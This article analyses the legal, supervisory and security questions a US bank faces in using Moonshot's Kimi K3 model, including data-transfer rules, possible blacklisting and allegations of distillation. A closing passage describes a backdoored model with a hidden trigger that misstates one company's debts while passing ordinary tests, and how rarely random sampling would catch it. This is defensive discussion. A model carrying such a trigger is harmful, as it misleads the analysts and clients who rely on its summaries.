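Selling bulk data to a covered person is prohibited, but buying a service from one is a restricted transaction, which the bank may make if it meets security requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Those requirements are meant to stop the covered person from reading the data. A language model has to read a loan file to summarise it, so a bank could hardly meet the requirements while using Moonshot's servers.

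Most of the rule does not apply to data transactions that are "ordinarily incident to and part of the provision of financial services", according to § 202.505 on CustomsMobile. A&O Shearman's *DOJ/CISA finalize new rules regarding data transfers to countries of concern* notes that this exemption can extend to a bank's outside suppliers. In the law firm's example of a transaction that is not exempt, a US bank hires a data scientist in a country of concern to develop an AI tool that the bank will sell as a separate product, and gives that person access to customers' bulk financial data. The hiring is a restricted transaction because the product is not part of the bank's financial services.

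A bank might argue that the exemption covers Kimi because summarising loan files is part of lending, but the word "ordinarily" makes this argument risky. A mortgage in Texas doesn't normally involve a Chinese AI company in the way that a payment to a supplier in Shanghai normally involves a Chinese bank. A careful bank would get the Justice Department's view before relying on the exemption.

None of this affects a comparison of Walmart's and Target's accounts, which contains no customer data. The rule also doesn't prevent the bank from running K3 on its own machines, since Moonshot receives no data. Using Fireworks, an American company, shouldn't give a covered person access either, provided that Moonshot gets no customer data under its agreement with Fireworks.

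### What bank supervisors look at

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervise most large US banks. The agencies' guidance does not forbid Chinese models, but a bank that chose one would have to explain many things to its regulators.

The main guidance on outside suppliers is the agencies' joint text of June 2023. *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), in which the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups proposed changes, cites it. Under this guidance, a bank should investigate a supplier before signing, keep checking it afterwards and plan how to leave. The bank remains responsible for the work it hands over. American Fintech Council (2026), one of the groups behind the proposals, argued that such guidance fits AI badly because suppliers keep updating their models, so a test soon goes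 out of date. A bank that downloads K3 largely avoids this problem because it can repeat its tests on the same weights next year, which it can't do with a service that Moonshot updates.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance that banks had followed since 2011. It leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so it does not cover K3 itself, but it may cover some of K3's work. The guidance applies to complex methods that use financial theory to produce estimates, and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. If Kimi built a model that a bank then used to value a loan portfolio, the bank would probably have to treat that model like one its own staff had written.

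The guidance also says that a bank using a supplier's model should understand its design, the data behind it and its performance, and keep checking its results. K3's open weights make its performance easy to test, but they don't show what Moonshot trained it on. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that banks would face no criticism simply for departing from the guidance, and that the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

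On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents that adds no new requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider how much harm an error could do, whether the bank could reverse it, how sensitive the data is, and where the system came from. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Most of Moonshot's skills produce drafts from company information, which would put them near the bottom of the OCC's four risk tiers if a person controls each step. A credit file that recommends whether to lend would rank higher.

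The framework also covers stopping an agent and reconstructing what it did, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. A bank that runs Kimi on its own machines can keep every record and cut off the model immediately. If it used Moonshot's hosted agents, it would depend partly on Moonshot's logs.

According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from October, the three supervisory agencies were already questioning banks about their advanced AI, including whether they use models developed in China. The agencies declined to comment. Such questions don't amount to a ban, but a bank's managers would want a good answer ready before a team in a distant office installs Kimi Work.

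### Head office, branch and subsidiary

Whether the user works for a foreign branch or a foreign subsidiary makes a large difference, because a branch is legally part of the US bank, while a subsidiary is a separate company under local law. The securities firm that Citi is setting up in Shanghai will be a subsidiary.

Under the Justice Department's rule, a US bank's branch in Beijing is a US person like its head office, so the bank couldn't avoid the restrictions by uploading American customers' records from China. A subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai, however, is a foreign company and could itself be a covered person, so the US parent would have to be careful about sending it American customers' data.

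But analysts in Shanghai would rarely need such data, because they would mostly study companies listed in mainland China. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are also unavailable there, so Shanghai is the most plausible place for a US bank to use Moonshot's own service, subject to the Chinese rules on data and securities firms.

The bank would still have to keep Kimi away from systems that hold American records. Kimi Work can read files on the user's computer, so an analyst whose computer has access to the bank's global client database could expose those records by accident. A separate workspace without access to that database would be safer than a written instruction not to upload the records.

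A Chinese subsidiary could also face conflicting pressure from the two governments. Beijing threatened countermeasures after Washington talked of sanctions over alleged technology theft, according to CNews. If head office told its Shanghai staff to stop using Kimi because of American pressure, the bank might have to explain the decision to Chinese officials whose approval it needs for other business.

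### The allegations and Moonshot's reply

US officials have accused Moonshot of using restricted chips and copying American models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used additional computing power in Thailand. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Kratsios also said Moonshot had built a hard-to-detect system for large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow rivals to do it with Claude.

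Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House. Anthropic had first accused Moonshot of distillation in February. In early September, The Straits Times reported that Moonshot disputed claims that K3's performance came from distillation. Moonshot's general denial came before Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) on 10 September, which included the allegation about customers' conversations. The denial therefore doesn't address whether Moonshot sent customers' text to another company, which a bank would care about most.

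China's internet regulator opened an investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials visited both companies and interviewed executives because Beijing feared that military, police and corporate information had leaked to the US, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. The regulator is not known to have announced a result.

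The US Commerce Department is separately investigating whether Chinese companies obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels, and it too has published no known finding against Moonshot. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send high-end AI chips to Thailand and several other countries, with exceptions for American companies. If Moonshot does rely on computing power there, it may find it harder to add more.

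### What a blacklisting would change

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese companies that illegally copy American AI could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. As of early December, Moonshot is not known to be on it. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department added seven companies to the list on 23 November, including a Singapore unit of Moonshot's shareholder Alibaba. The full list in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) does not include Moonshot.

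In June, Washington was also holding off on blacklisting the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Bessent's threat could therefore go unfulfilled for a long time.

The two measures he mentioned would affect customers very differently:

| | Entity List | Treasury sanctions that block a company |
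|---|---|---|
| Sending Moonshot controlled chips, software or technology | Needs a licence, which officials normally refuse | Forbidden |
| Paying Moonshot for Kimi | Still allowed | Forbidden without permission |
| Running weights the bank already has | Still allowed | Unclear |

The Entity List restricts what can be sent to a listed company. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial. A bank could keep its Kimi subscription, but its engineers would need legal advice before sending software or technical files to Moonshot to fix a fault. Moonshot might also lose access to chips and suppliers, which could make its service slower or less reliable.

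Blocking sanctions would be much more serious, because a US bank and its foreign branches generally couldn't pay Moonshot or do other business with it. An American host that owed Moonshot a share of its revenue would probably have to stop offering K3 or get permission to continue. A copy on the bank's own machines would still work, but the bank's lawyers would have to decide whether the bank could keep using it.

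A bank might stop using Kimi if Moonshot were added to the Entity List, even though the law would still allow the bank to use it. Banks spend heavily to avoid sanctions trouble, and few managers would want to defend using a blacklisted supplier to save a few cents per document.

### The arguments for and against Chinese models

The simplest argument for using Kimi is its low price. When K3 came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis estimated its average cost at 95 cents per standard task, against $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Business Times' *What is China's Moonshot AI and why is it roiling markets?*. Older Chinese models cost between 2 and 33 cents. Many companies already use Chinese models. Singh cited figures showing that these models had made up at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter every week since February, and named Uber and Airbnb among the companies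 that acknowledge using them. Neither is a bank, though, and a travel company can more easily tolerate the risk of losing a supplier.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has defended Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's, and argued that people should use strong open models because they help AI spread. He has a commercial reason to argue this, since Nvidia sells chips to those who run the models. But banks have their own reason to want more suppliers. The American Fintech Council has warned about banks' dependence on a few cloud and AI companies. A model that several companies can host, or that a bank can run itself, would reduce that dependence, though the council wasn't recommending Chinese models.

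Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that anyone with enough computing power can run K3 without dealing with its maker. This answers much of the worry about data going to Beijing. The model's weights are just numbers and can't send documents anywhere, but the software around them can, so a bank would still need to inspect it. One of the code samples on K3's download page sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets the computer run program files supplied with the model. A bank's security team should read those files first and run the model on machines with no open connection to the internet.

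Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) says the OCC has warned banks about AI decisions that nobody can explain and about data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. The warning applies to American models too, but a bank may trust an American supplier more because the bank can sue it in a US court and US officials haven't accused the supplier of concealment.

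A model trained to play down one company's debts could pass every ordinary test and still mislead the analyst who covers that company. If one document in 100,000 triggered the behaviour, a test of 1,000 random documents would have only about a 1% chance of including such a document. No such flaw in K3 is publicly known.

A bank could reduce this risk by having a second model from another maker read the same documents and having a person review any disagreements. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the second model, the extra reading would cost about $1.13 per annual report, more than twice the 45 cents the bank saved by choosing K3 over Claude. But the bank would need it only for important decisions.
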